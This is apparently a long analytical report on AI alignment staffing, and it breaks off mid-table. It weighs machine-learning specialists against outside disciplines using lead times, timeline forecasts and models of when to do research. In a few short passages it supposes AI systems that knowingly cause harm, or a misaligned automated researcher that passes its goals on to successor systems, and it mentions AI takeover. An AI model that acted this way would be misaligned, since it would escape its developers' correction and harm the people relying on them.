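# How AI timelines and the stability of deep learning affect which disciplines alignment research needs

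## The dispute over whom alignment research should hire

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The people who fund and run this research disagree about who should do it. Some would fill nearly every post with machine-learning specialists, whose main skill is training, testing and analysing neural networks. Others want more disciplinary diversity, meaning a larger share of researchers trained mainly outside machine learning and a wider range of fields among them, such as neuroscience, economics, mathematics and philosophy. Much of the disagreement stems from different forecasts of how soon very capable AI will arrive and whether developers will still build AI the way they do today when it does.

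In *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI announced that it planned to hire social scientists full time, because human bias and emotion affect any method that relies on human judgment. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* raises the opposite concern. Its author estimated that the world had about 300 alignment researchers at the time, and wrote that many of them were doing "blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML models".

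More recently, the case for outsiders has attracted substantial funding. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund that includes £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the 60 funded projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields.

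### What each kind of researcher would do

Today's leading AI systems are built with deep learning, which trains neural networks. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights, run examples through the network, score the outputs, and use a learning rule to shift each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* names three ingredients of deep learning: the architecture (how the network is laid out), the learning rule, and the training signal (the score).

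Developers choose a model's training data and how its answers are scored, but they do not write its behaviour directly, so it may not behave as they intended. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* points out that a model can do well on its training score and still act unsafely in a different setting, for instance because it meets unfamiliar inputs or the score rewarded the wrong thing. The score is often a person's opinion of an answer, and UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists reasons why such opinions go wrong systematically, such as limited attention and moral blind spots.

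Robust training is a typical job for a machine-learning specialist and a central part of Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Developers can correct a model only on the inputs they have tried, and careful checking takes a lot of work. So the specialist looks for inputs that make the model misbehave, adds them to the training data, trains again, and tests whether the failures have gone. If the model can estimate its own uncertainty, the specialist uses the estimates to choose which cases to check. This work requires access to a large model and a lot of computing power, but a method that works can be used right away in the next training run.

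A neuroscientist would more likely study mice. Asterisk's essay describes a theory in which one part of the brain learns and another, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the rewards it learns from. The task is to find the circuits that make social behaviour rewarding, for example by comparing related species with different social instincts. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and push the animal to seek company. An AI developer who understood such circuits well enough could try to write a reward function based on them.

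Economists have long studied how to pay someone whose work the employer cannot fully watch. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* starts from Carroll's 2015 theorem that an employer who does not know everything an employee could do should offer a linear contract, which pays a fixed fraction α of output y (w = αy). The proof assumes that the employee cannot do severe damage, such as sabotage, but nobody can assume this about a capable AI agent. The open problem is to find the best contract when reducing the chance of harm always makes the agent less useful.

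Complexity theorists study how much computation a problem requires. One proposal for supervising very capable AI is debate, in which two AI systems argue over a question that a human could not settle alone, and the human judges which gave the more truthful and useful information. Theorists have proved that in a recent version, prover-estimator debate, the prover's claims are mostly correct in equilibrium, when neither system can gain by changing its strategy. But the proof relies on an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks for a proof that the exponential running time is unavoidable, or a counterexample.

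Philosophers could help clarify the DeepMind paper's definition of misalignment. Shah and colleagues define it as an AI system *knowingly* causing harm against its developer's intent. They class harm that a system causes unknowingly as a mistake, which ordinary testing should mostly catch. The distinction depends on what it means for a network to know something. In a footnote, they adopt a very broad notion of knowledge, which includes "instinctive" biases and even cases where training has taught the model to believe sincerely that a harmful act is good. A philosopher could work out conditions for knowledge that an experimenter can test. Another question is whose intent counts. Irving and Lau raise it in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, a write-up of a talk that Geoffrey Irving gave in October 2025 as UK AISI's chief scientist. They define alignment as ensuring that AI systems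 do what humans want, and immediately ask which humans, and what "want" means.

In practice the jobs overlap. *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, a research agenda, pairs theorists who look for guarantees with experimenters in machine learning and cognitive science who check whether the theory applies to real systems. One of the 60 grants went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford researchers with a background in physics, to test a new algorithm for training neural networks, which is a core machine learning topic. Disciplinary diversity describes researchers' training and doesn't limit the topics they work on.

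### Dates and methods

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress. A timeline is a probability distribution over its arrival date. Someone with "short timelines" might put half the probability before 2031 and still leave a tenth after 2050.

The deadline for a piece of alignment research is the date after which it can no longer affect the outcome. This can be well before transformative AI arrives, since developers need time to build a finding into their systems. Lead time is the years between hiring or funding a researcher and the first result that developers can use. A researcher hired or funded in year t, with lead time L, can help only if t + L comes before the deadline.

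The deep-learning paradigm is the practice of building AI by training large neural networks with a lot of data and computation. A paradigm change is a change in how AI is built that makes much current alignment work inapplicable. A new network design that leaves existing safety methods working does not count, even if engineers consider it a major advance.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument over staffing goes as follows.

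1. People from other disciplines have longer lead times than machine-learning specialists.
2. Work finished after the deadline is worth little.
3. Machine-learning skill is worth most if developers go on building AI as they do now.
4. If the method changes, machine-learning skill loses value and other disciplines gain.
5. The future is uncertain, and extra researchers of one kind add less and less, so a funder should spread the posts.

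The case against hiring outsiders if AI comes early is that their research may take too long to be ready. Shah and colleagues apply this reasoning to safety approaches, writing that some could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but that it is unclear whether these will be ready in time. Since they find it plausible that powerful AI arrives by 2030, they concentrate on measures that developers can easily apply to current systems. Asterisk's essay acknowledges a similar problem in neuroscience, where testing the theory of brain rewards would take large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years.

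Both remarks, however, are about how long research takes, not how long people take to become useful, which is the subject of premise 1. A complexity theorist can start tomorrow on a published open problem, while a machine-learning specialist can spend ten years on a theory of why networks generalise. The slowness of brain mapping therefore does not settle the factual question of whether outsiders as a group take longer to become useful.

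*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the usual argument for premise 3. The closer superintelligent AI is, the more confident alignment researchers can be that its developers will use the techniques the researchers have been experimenting on. Results from experiments on the wrong architecture may matter less, so safety research on current machine-learning methods is more likely to be relevant if timelines are short.

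Premise 4 contains two claims that need separate support, that a new paradigm would make machine-learning work less valuable and that it would make other disciplines more valuable. Shah and colleagues concede the first about their own programme. If a new paradigm replaced the current one, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to reconsider the whole approach. It does not follow that other disciplines would gain. Neuroscience would gain if the new method resembled the brain. According to Asterisk, the theory of brain rewards has little to offer AI safety if large language models (the networks behind today's chatbots) turn out to be enough, and more if AI becomes brain-like. The economist's contract problem does not involve neural networks, so its value would stay about the same. Outsiders as a group would gain *relative* to machine-learning specialists, which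 is enough for a funder dividing a fixed number of posts, but how much each field gains depends on the new method.

People with quite different expectations support the last premise. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* justifies the company's grant to the Alignment Project partly on the grounds that progress may depend on breakthroughs that "change the shape of the alignment problem". OpenAI keeps the work that needs frontier models and heavy computing for itself and pays outsiders for "uncorrelated" work, which would still matter if today's methods failed to scale. Steven Byrnes expects today's methods to stall, and in *My AGI safety research* (2025) he too wants the field to hedge its bets. Irving and Lau rely more on diminishing returns. They estimate that alignment has received a few thousand person-years of work, most of it on a handful of approaches, so a new angle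 may have a better chance of making a substantial difference than in a mature field. That is a reasonable bet, though some angles may be unexplored because they lead nowhere.

### Four cases

The two arrival dates and two methods combine into four cases. Arrival is *early* if a machine-learning specialist who starts today could deliver before the deadline but an outsider who starts today could not. It is *late* if both could. The table shows the hiring that follows from the premises in each case, if the funder knows which case holds.

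| | AI is still built as now | The method has changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Early arrival** | Machine-learning specialists, almost exclusively | No clear answer: specialists know the wrong systems, new outsiders finish too late |
| **Late arrival** | Mostly specialists, with outsiders where extra specialists add little | Mostly outsiders, chosen to suit the new method |

People who argue about staffing usually describe two of these cases: short timelines with today's methods, and long timelines with some unknown future method. This leaves out short timelines with a changed method. Pairing the date with the method makes some sense, because fewer years leave less time to develop a rival to deep learning, but neither premise implies the other.

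Automated AI research could lead to a change of method that makes advanced AI arrive early. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems will take over much of the work of improving AI, and that progress could then speed up so much that new capabilities appear before anyone has prepared for them. They expect the current paradigm to hold for the foreseeable future, but if automated research can very quickly find better versions of today's systems, it might also find a different kind of system as fast.

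This case is awkward for hiring because the machine-learning specialist delivers on time, but for a kind of system that developers no longer build, while the neuroscientist who starts today is still collecting data. Work that does not depend on the architecture and is already well advanced could help, as could people who can move to a new kind of system within months. Neither is the same as hiring from a particular discipline, so someone who accepts all five premises and is certain that AI will arrive early must also believe that the method will stay the same to have a complete argument for hiring only machine-learning specialists.

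### A funder with 100 posts

Suppose a funder has 100 research posts to fill this year. Every post costs the same, and there are enough good candidates in every discipline. The funder gives m posts to machine-learning specialists and the remaining 100 − m to people from other disciplines.

Two advisers agree that the chance of early arrival is 50%, and that the chance of a changed method is 30%. (The numbers are only for illustration.) The first adviser thinks that the method can change only if AI comes late. The second thinks that the date and the method have nothing to do with each other. Their agreement hides quite different forecasts:

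| Case | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Early, same method | 50% | 35% |
| Early, changed method | 0% | 15% |
| Late, same method | 20% | 35% |
| Late, changed method | 30% | 15% |

The first adviser considers it twice as likely as the second does that advanced AI will arrive late and use a different method, which is the case where outsiders are most useful. So two people can agree on timelines and on how likely deep learning is to be replaced, and still have reason to hire differently.

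In symbols, the funder wants to choose m so as to make this sum as large as possible:

p₁V₁(m) + p₂V₂(m) + p₃V₃(m) + p₄V₄(m)

Each p is the probability of one case, in the order of the table, and each V is the value of the research that the 100 people produce in that case. The five premises are claims about the V's. Long lead times and the deadline mean that outsiders add little to V₁ and V₂. Specialists add more to V₁ and V₃, where the method stays the same, than to V₂ and V₄. Diminishing returns mean that the ninetieth specialist adds less than the tenth in every case. To determine m, the funder also needs estimates of the lead times, the chance of a paradigm change, and how much of a specialist's work would survive one.

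## How long a newcomer takes to contribute, and the chance of being in time

The funder with 100 posts first needs to know how much longer outsiders take to contribute than machine-learning specialists. Nobody seems to have followed both groups from hiring to the first result that a developer uses, so the evidence is indirect and comes from fellowships that bring newcomers into alignment and from studies of scientists who change topic. On this evidence, an outsider who is already a trained researcher probably takes a year or two longer than a specialist. Someone who still has to do a PhD takes much longer, but so does a future machine-learning specialist who has yet to do one.

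### Fellowships for newcomers

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. Its summer 2026 programme ran for 12 weeks, which is long enough to start a project, but most fellows need longer to publish a paper. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 12 of 87 fellows in cohort 9.0 had at least one tracked paper after about six months, compared with 57 of 75 in cohorts 6.0 and 6.1 combined after roughly two years.

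The typical wait for a first paper therefore seems to be between six months and two years. Time alone doesn't explain the differences between cohorts, though, because 94% of cohort 6.1 had published but only 62% of the earlier cohort 6.0. Counting papers also overstates how often newcomers produce results that developers can use. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, 68% of the 72 respondents had published alignment research, but the most common kind of publication was a post on the internet forum LessWrong.

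None of these figures separates fellows trained in machine learning from the rest, but the selection rules show how MATS rates experience from other fields. For its experimental track, MATS multiplied an applicant's research-skills score by 1.0 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. Research skills made up half of the total score, so an outstanding researcher from a distant field could lose a fifth of the maximum total before MATS considered their programming ability. The multipliers reflect MATS's judgment of how well experience transfers, and nobody has checked that judgment against what the fellows went on to do.

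MATS (2026) did check another of its criteria, scores on the programming test CodeSignal. In three cohorts, the scores predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with how mentors later rated the fellows' work. Most people who did badly on the test never became fellows, so programming may still matter, but among people who can already program reasonably well, being better at it does not seem to help much. Earlier publications were the best predictor of later ones in the two most recent cohorts with data, which is encouraging for experienced researchers from any field.

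The PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is closer to the case in dispute because it deliberately recruits from other disciplines. In 2024, 12 fellows, most with at least a PhD, worked with alignment mentors for three months. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, which are tools for splitting a neural network's internal activity into separate features. He found that certain features tend to appear together, contrary to the common assumption that they appear independently. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked out new terms in singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn.

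Within three months, both produced something that alignment researchers cared about, and six of the eight mentors who rated the outcome gave it 7 out of 10 or higher. However, PIBBSS picked these highlights itself and gives no overall success rate. The feedback also included a request for more technical support with experiments, where one would expect outsiders to struggle.

If outsiders took much longer to move into alignment research, more of them should need a second fellowship. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up 647 alumni of nine programmes and found that 3 of 31 PIBBSS fellows (10%) had later done another fellowship, compared with 15 of 218 MATS fellows (7%). There is no sign of a large gap, but the PIBBSS group is far too small for a firm conclusion, and Clay could only count people who list their fellowships on LinkedIn.

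A PhD usually takes three or four years in Britain and five or six in the United States. A funder who pays for one today gets a trained researcher at the end and the first useful result perhaps a year later. Much of the apparent slowness of other disciplines may come from comparing a machine-learning specialist who is already trained with a philosopher or neuroscientist who is not.

### What scientists lose by changing field

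The largest study of such moves is *The pivot penalty in research* by Hill and colleagues (Nature, 2025). They measured how far each new paper or patent departs from its author's earlier work. For papers, they compared the journals the new paper cites with those the author used to cite. The further people moved, the less impact their new work had.

Citations are an imperfect guide here. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which reviewed an earlier version of the paper, praised the data but noted that the rewards of a move may arrive at a different time, journals' preferences may have changed, and journals are not the same as fields. People may also change field because their work was going badly, in which case the move didn't cause their difficulties.

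Research on specialisation avoids part of this problem by comparing scientists with themselves at different times. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that when a biomedical researcher's specialisation rises by one standard deviation, the impact of their papers rises by 25.7%. This benefit shrinks over a career but never becomes a loss. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* finds that the most productive tenth of scientists switch topics less than their colleagues during the first 12 years of their careers, but more after that.

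These studies measure how influential the work is, but premise 1 is about how long it takes. They make it likely that an outsider's first alignment papers will be weaker than their usual work, but they don't show that the papers will be late. The penalty also depends on how far a person moves from their own field. An economist who works on contracts for AI agents hardly moves, while a biologist who starts analyzing neural networks moves a long way, as does a machine-learning specialist who turns to the theory of cooperation. A funder who wants outsiders to contribute quickly should look for experienced ones and give them problems close to what they already know.

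The calculations below assume a lead time of one year for a trained machine-learning specialist, three years for a trained outsider who must learn a good deal of machine learning, five years for someone who starts a short PhD now, and ten years for slow foundational work such as brain mapping. The five- and ten-year figures are fairly safe assumptions, but the one- and three-year figures are guesses, and probably optimistic, because developers still have to work published results into their training methods.

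### Three forecasts of three different events

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, published his timeline in March 2026. He forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this event because plans need to have produced results by roughly that point. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

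Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is one of the best-known people with short timelines. He forecasts when AI will be able to match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. As of March 2026, his single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years.

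*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's latest survey of a panel of experts. The survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined demandingly as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median year is 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, so their unconditional median would be later than 2050.

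Some of the 20-year gap between Kokotajlo's median and the panel's therefore exists because they are forecasting different things. An AI system could become impossible to control well before it outperforms nearly all lawyers, accountants and managers. In that case, the deadline for alignment research comes before the panel's date for AGI, even if the panel is right.

### How much of the value survives the wait

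Suppose that a project is worth V if it is finished before the deadline and nothing if it is finished afterwards. Write F(L) for the chance that the deadline falls within the lead time L. The project is in time with probability 1 − F(L), so its expected value is V × (1 − F(L)), and

share of value kept = 1 − F(L)

Ord now thinks he was wrong to conclude, after finishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, that he had no time left to write another. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, counting the planning, the contract, the writing, the wait for publication and at least a year for people to read it. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would have had without that risk.

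The table applies the formula to all three forecasts, with each forecaster's own event as the deadline.

| Lead time | Kokotajlo | Ord | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| 3 years | 68% | 90% | 94% |
| 5 years | 45% | 80% | 90% |
| 10 years | 27% | 57% | 81% |

Ord's figures for three and five years are his own. The other two come from a lognormal distribution that matches his 10% point and his median. Kokotajlo's figures come from drawing straight lines between the probabilities he gives for particular dates. Both sets of figures count years from March 2026. The panel's column is much rougher because it converts the 40% chance by 2050 into a constant yearly risk of about 2%.

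Dividing one row by another shows how much more valuable a slower project must be to match a faster one in expectation. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, a five-year project must be twice as valuable as a one-year project (0.90 ÷ 0.45). Under Ord's it must be about 1.24 times as valuable, and under the panel's about 1.09 times. With a three-year lead time, which is closer to a trained outsider's, the figures are about 1.3, 1.1 and 1.04.

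These losses are small compared with the differences in value between research projects, which can easily reach a factor of two. Ord argues that a slow project with ten times the impact of a quick one is still the better choice even if the risk of missing the deadline halves its value. Premise 2 therefore rules out much less than it first appears to. It rules out slow research for someone who is sure that AI will arrive in two or three years, but hardly anyone who publishes a full distribution is that sure. Even under Kokotajlo's forecast, a trained outsider keeps about two thirds of their value.

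The same numbers give the chance of early arrival, meaning a deadline that a specialist would meet but an outsider would miss. If a specialist needs one year to contribute and an outsider needs five, the chance is 45% for Kokotajlo, 19% for Ord and 8% for the panel. If the outsider needs only three years, it falls to 22%, 9% and 4%. Both of the funder's advisers assumed 50%, which is higher than any of these.

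The formula leaves out the results a researcher produces after the first one, and including them counts against outsiders. Suppose that everyone delivers one equally valuable result a year once their lead time is over. Over the first ten years, without any deadline, a researcher who starts delivering in year 3 produces 80% as much as one who starts in year 1. Under Ord's forecast, this falls to 75%, and under Kokotajlo's to 66%. For a researcher who starts in year 5, the shares are 60%, 52% and 42%. Most of the loss is unrelated to AI timelines. Researchers who start later produce less over any fixed period, so a funder of cancer research would have to accept a similar loss.

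### More than one deadline

So far, each forecast has supplied a single deadline at which work loses all its value. But work may lose some of its value before the deadline, or keep some after it.

Automated AI research could bring the deadline forward. Ord worries that a misaligned system that helps design its successor could pass on its goals, so that one failure affects a whole line of later systems. Research on how to align the first automated researchers would then have to be ready before those systems take over the work, which might be years before AI changes the rest of the world. Some people in the field put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. On those estimates, a five-year project that has to finish before then has about a 50% chance of being in time, so it keeps about half its value, close to the figure from Kokotajlo's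 forecast.

Automated research would bring some deadlines forward more than others. Ord thinks it probably won't cause an explosion in capabilities, and that even a very intelligent system might lack the practical experience to do senior jobs. He guesses such a system could take from six months to 20 years to catch up, depending on the job. Economists who study how AI agents should behave in companies and markets might have that long to be useful. But a method for checking an automated researcher's goals would be needed as soon as automated research begins.

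Partial results also soften the deadline. If unfinished work keeps a fraction q of its full value, the formula becomes

share of value kept = 1 − (1 − q) × F(L)

With q = 0.25, a five-year project under Kokotajlo's forecast keeps 59% of its value instead of 45%, and a ten-year project keeps 45% instead of 27%. The right value of q depends on the work. A neuroscientist who has mapped half of the relevant circuits can publish them, and a theorist who fails to prove a guarantee may find a counterexample that gives developers reason to avoid a bad method. But half a proof may be worth nothing unless AI systems can finish it.

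Slow adoption by developers makes research less likely to be in time. If a company needs two years to build a finding into its training methods, a three-year research project takes five years to affect them. This delay also affects specialists, but probably less, because they more often work inside the companies or on methods the companies already use.

### What a slowdown would change

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. He hopes that pacing would gain a year or two. If a slowdown delays the deadline by d years, regardless of when it would have come, the share of value kept rises to 1 − F(L − d). The table shows the row for a five-year lead time, recomputed with this formula.

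| Five-year lead time | Kokotajlo | Ord | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 45% | 80% | 90% |
| One extra year | 50% | 85% | 92% |
| Two extra years | 68% | 90% | 94% |

Two extra years from a slowdown matter a great deal under Kokotajlo's forecast but very little under the panel's. In his forecast, the second year adds far more than the first because he places so much probability between early 2029 and early 2030. A slowdown also helps long projects more than short ones. Under his forecast, two extra years add 23 percentage points to a five-year project's chance of being in time, but only 10 to a one-year project's, which can't rise above 100%. The person with the shortest timelines therefore has the most reason to hire more outsiders if a slowdown becomes likely.

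The calculation assumes that every developer who might reach the threshold slows down in time. An agreement among a few American companies could leave the date almost unchanged if another developer were close behind. An agreement that took three years to negotiate would come too late in the 32% of cases where Kokotajlo's forecast puts the deadline before then.

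## Whether research should be aimed at early or late arrival

A researcher who can finish in time still has to decide which arrival date to prepare for. The value of preparing for a date depends on its probability multiplied by its leverage, meaning how much a unit of work improves the outcome if AI arrives then, so the most likely date is not always the best choice.

Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late. Suppose also that one more researcher preparing for early arrival would lower the risk of catastrophe by 5 in 100,000 if AI came early, while one preparing for late arrival would lower it by only 1 in 100,000 if AI came late. The expected reduction per 100,000 is then 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 from preparing for early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from preparing for late arrival, so the researcher should prepare for early arrival even though it is less likely.

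With forecasts from 2026, the best-known models of this choice mostly imply that research should be aimed at early arrival. But one of them implies the opposite if most past work was aimed at early arrival, and nobody has measured whether it was. None of the models compares disciplines, so even a firm answer about timing would not show which disciplines alignment research needs.

### The direct value of extra work

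Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), compared two cases while working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the "soon" case (S), roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years. In the "later" case (L), it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. He wrote the value of a little extra work on either case X as

v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

Here p(X) is the probability of facing case X, and m(X), the leverage, is the chance that the extra work solves the problem in that case.

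To estimate m, he needed to know how quickly extra work loses value as the total grows. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, even to the nearest factor of ten. Suppose the work required could be anything from 100 to 1,000,000 person-years, with each factor of ten in that range equally likely. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 person-years then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from 10,000 to 100,000. The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of total work, so one more person-year is worth a tenth as much when the total is ten times larger.

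Write r(X) for all the relevant work that people will have done on the problem by the time they need a solution. Write n(X) for how useful work done today is, compared with work done when the AI is close and its nature is clearer. Then m(X) is proportional to n(X)/r(X), and dividing one case by the other gives

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

A result above 1 favours work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of each ratio from his colleagues and used the medians:

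- **Probability, p(S)/p(L) = 0.22.** If AI arrives within 70 years at all, this puts an 18% chance on the first 20.
- **Relevance, n(S)/n(L) = 1.5.** People can see more clearly what will help if AI comes soon.
- **Total work, r(L)/r(S) = 10.** If AI comes later, ten times as much work will have gone into the problem, so one more unit adds less.

The result is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. By this estimate, work on early arrival is about three times as valuable as work on late arrival, even though his colleagues thought late arrival more than four times as likely. The main reason is that so few people would have time to work on early arrival.

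The inputs are unreliable. Eight people estimated the probability ratio, and five estimated each of the other inputs. Answers for total work ranged from 1.4 to 30. Multiplying the lowest answers together gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

He also admitted that the result depends heavily on assuming that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work. If it rose with the square root instead, ten times as much work would make an extra unit only about three times less valuable. The result would fall from 3.3 to 1.0, and neither case would have an advantage.

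Returns might even increase for a while. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, assume that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so that work achieves little until it reaches a certain level and then achieves a lot. Someone who expects AI soon might then still do better to prepare for late arrival, because a few years would be too short to reach the steep part of the curve. They found that this is only occasionally the better choice. Success must be unlikely at first but within reach in a few decades, other catastrophes must be improbable in the meantime, and influence over AI developers must either stay affordable or matter little.

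### When today's work attracts more work

In the direct model, work done today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt built another model in which a field grows because of the work and attention it has already received.

Let h(X) be all the work that people have done on case X so far, and suppose that it grows by a steady percentage each year. One extra unit today makes the total larger by a fraction 1/h(X). Since the growth builds on itself, the total remains larger by the same fraction every year until AI arrives. With logarithmic returns, a total that is 1% larger adds the same amount to the chance of success whether it is large or small, so the arrival date drops out. What remains is

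v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

By the median estimate, people had done three times as much work on late arrival as on early arrival. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on late arrival is worth about one and a half times as much as work on early arrival.

This model favours late arrival too much because it lets the field grow exponentially for decades without levelling off. It also assumes that work on one case doesn't help with the other. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the true figure to lie between 0.66 and 3.3. That is close enough to 1 that an unusually good opportunity in either case is often better than a typical one in the other, and the same should apply to an unusually good candidate.

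### The same models with forecasts from 2026

The table replaces the 2015 probabilities with the forecasts by Kokotajlo, Ord and the expert panel. It keeps every other input and again compares the next 20 years with the 50 after that, counting from March 2026. Ord's ratio comes from a curve fitted to his median and 80% interval. Kokotajlo's ratio is a minimum because it is calculated as if all his remaining probability falls within 70 years.

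| | 2015 median | Kokotajlo | Ord | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio, p(S)/p(L) | 0.22 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Direct model | 3.3 | 85 | 39 | 12 |
| Growth model | 0.66 | 17 | 7.8 | 2.4 |

Both models now imply that research should be aimed at early arrival under all three forecasts. In the growth model, this holds whenever the probability of arrival within the next 20 years is above a quarter, and even the panel puts that probability at nearly half.

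However, almost nobody in the staffing dispute would call 2045 early. Cotton-Barratt put the boundary at 20 years because he thought different strategies made sense before and after it, and he invited readers to choose a different one. For hiring, a boundary of about five years makes more sense, because that is the lead time for someone who starts a short PhD now. The next table compares arrival within five years with arrival in the 20 years after that.

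Moving the boundary also affects the other inputs. If early arrival is about three years away and late arrival about 15, the field has 12 more years to grow in the late case. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the field's people and much of its money, at 10–25% a year. At 10%, total work would roughly triple in 12 years, and at 25% it would grow almost fifteenfold. The table includes a ratio of 3 as well as the original 10.

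| | Kokotajlo | Ord | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio | 1.6 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Direct model, total-work ratio 10 | 24 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Direct model, total-work ratio 3 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Growth model, past-work ratio 3 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Growth model, past-work ratio 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The direct model still favours early arrival, although only slightly under Ord's and the panel's forecasts if the field grows slowly. The growth model can favour either early or late arrival, depending on the past-work ratio. In 2015 the median guess was that people had done three times as much work on late arrival as on early arrival. Since then the field has grown a great deal, and much of the new work concerns today's models. If early arrival has now received three times as much work as late arrival, the growth model favours late arrival even under Kokotajlo's forecast.

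Two people can accept the same forecast and still disagree about whether to aim research at early or late arrival. They may disagree about whether research draws in more researchers, or about what the field has been doing for the last ten years, and better forecasts would not settle either question.

### Work to do now and work to leave for later

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) addresses the same problem by considering different kinds of work. One reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. A researcher who spends ten years making one sort of AI safe may learn that the danger came from another sort, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the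 expected value of the same research done later.

Other considerations favour acting early:

- **Course setting.** If a field is heading in the wrong direction, turning it sooner saves more wasted work.
- **Self-improvement.** A degree or better management pays off for longer if it comes first.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting might bring in a hundred hours of other people's work.
- **Serial depth.** Some research consists of steps that have to follow one another, so extra people cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this one.

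He concluded that people should spend the next ten years mainly on finding the right direction and building up the field, and leave most of the specific research until afterwards. He wrote that growth or a better direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value.

That advice relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, then 26 years away. Ord's median for transformative AI, a higher threshold, is now 2038. The expected date has hardly moved, but the time left has more than halved. Nearsightedness is therefore a weaker reason to wait than it was in 2014, and an investment that takes 20 years to produce results is much less attractive.

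These considerations apply across disciplines. Funding a PhD is self-improvement in this sense, whether the student is in philosophy or machine learning. Asking whether the field is working on the right problem is course setting, which may suit a philosopher or an economist better than someone running experiments. Nearsightedness affects slow research in any field. A neuroscientist who maps brain circuits because future AI might be brain-like is making the kind of specific, distant bet that Ord advised postponing. The reason to start anyway is serial depth, since nobody can fit ten years of mapping into the last two years before that AI arrives.

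### What success would be worth at each date

This report has so far assumed that preventing a catastrophe is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Forethought, a research organisation, drops this assumption in a January 2026 note, which compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI, progress is then very fast, and governments have hardly prepared. By 2035, there may have been a slump after today's methods reached their limits, and China might lead. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and safety researchers have had almost 20 more years to learn.

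In their note, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill separate the chance of avoiding an AI takeover from how good the future would be without one. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point achieves more if the future it saves is better. Each of them estimated the quality of that future by multiplying four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes power, that no other catastrophe intervenes, that people with good enough values have influence, and that their values survive reflection and bargaining.

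| Value of a future without AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
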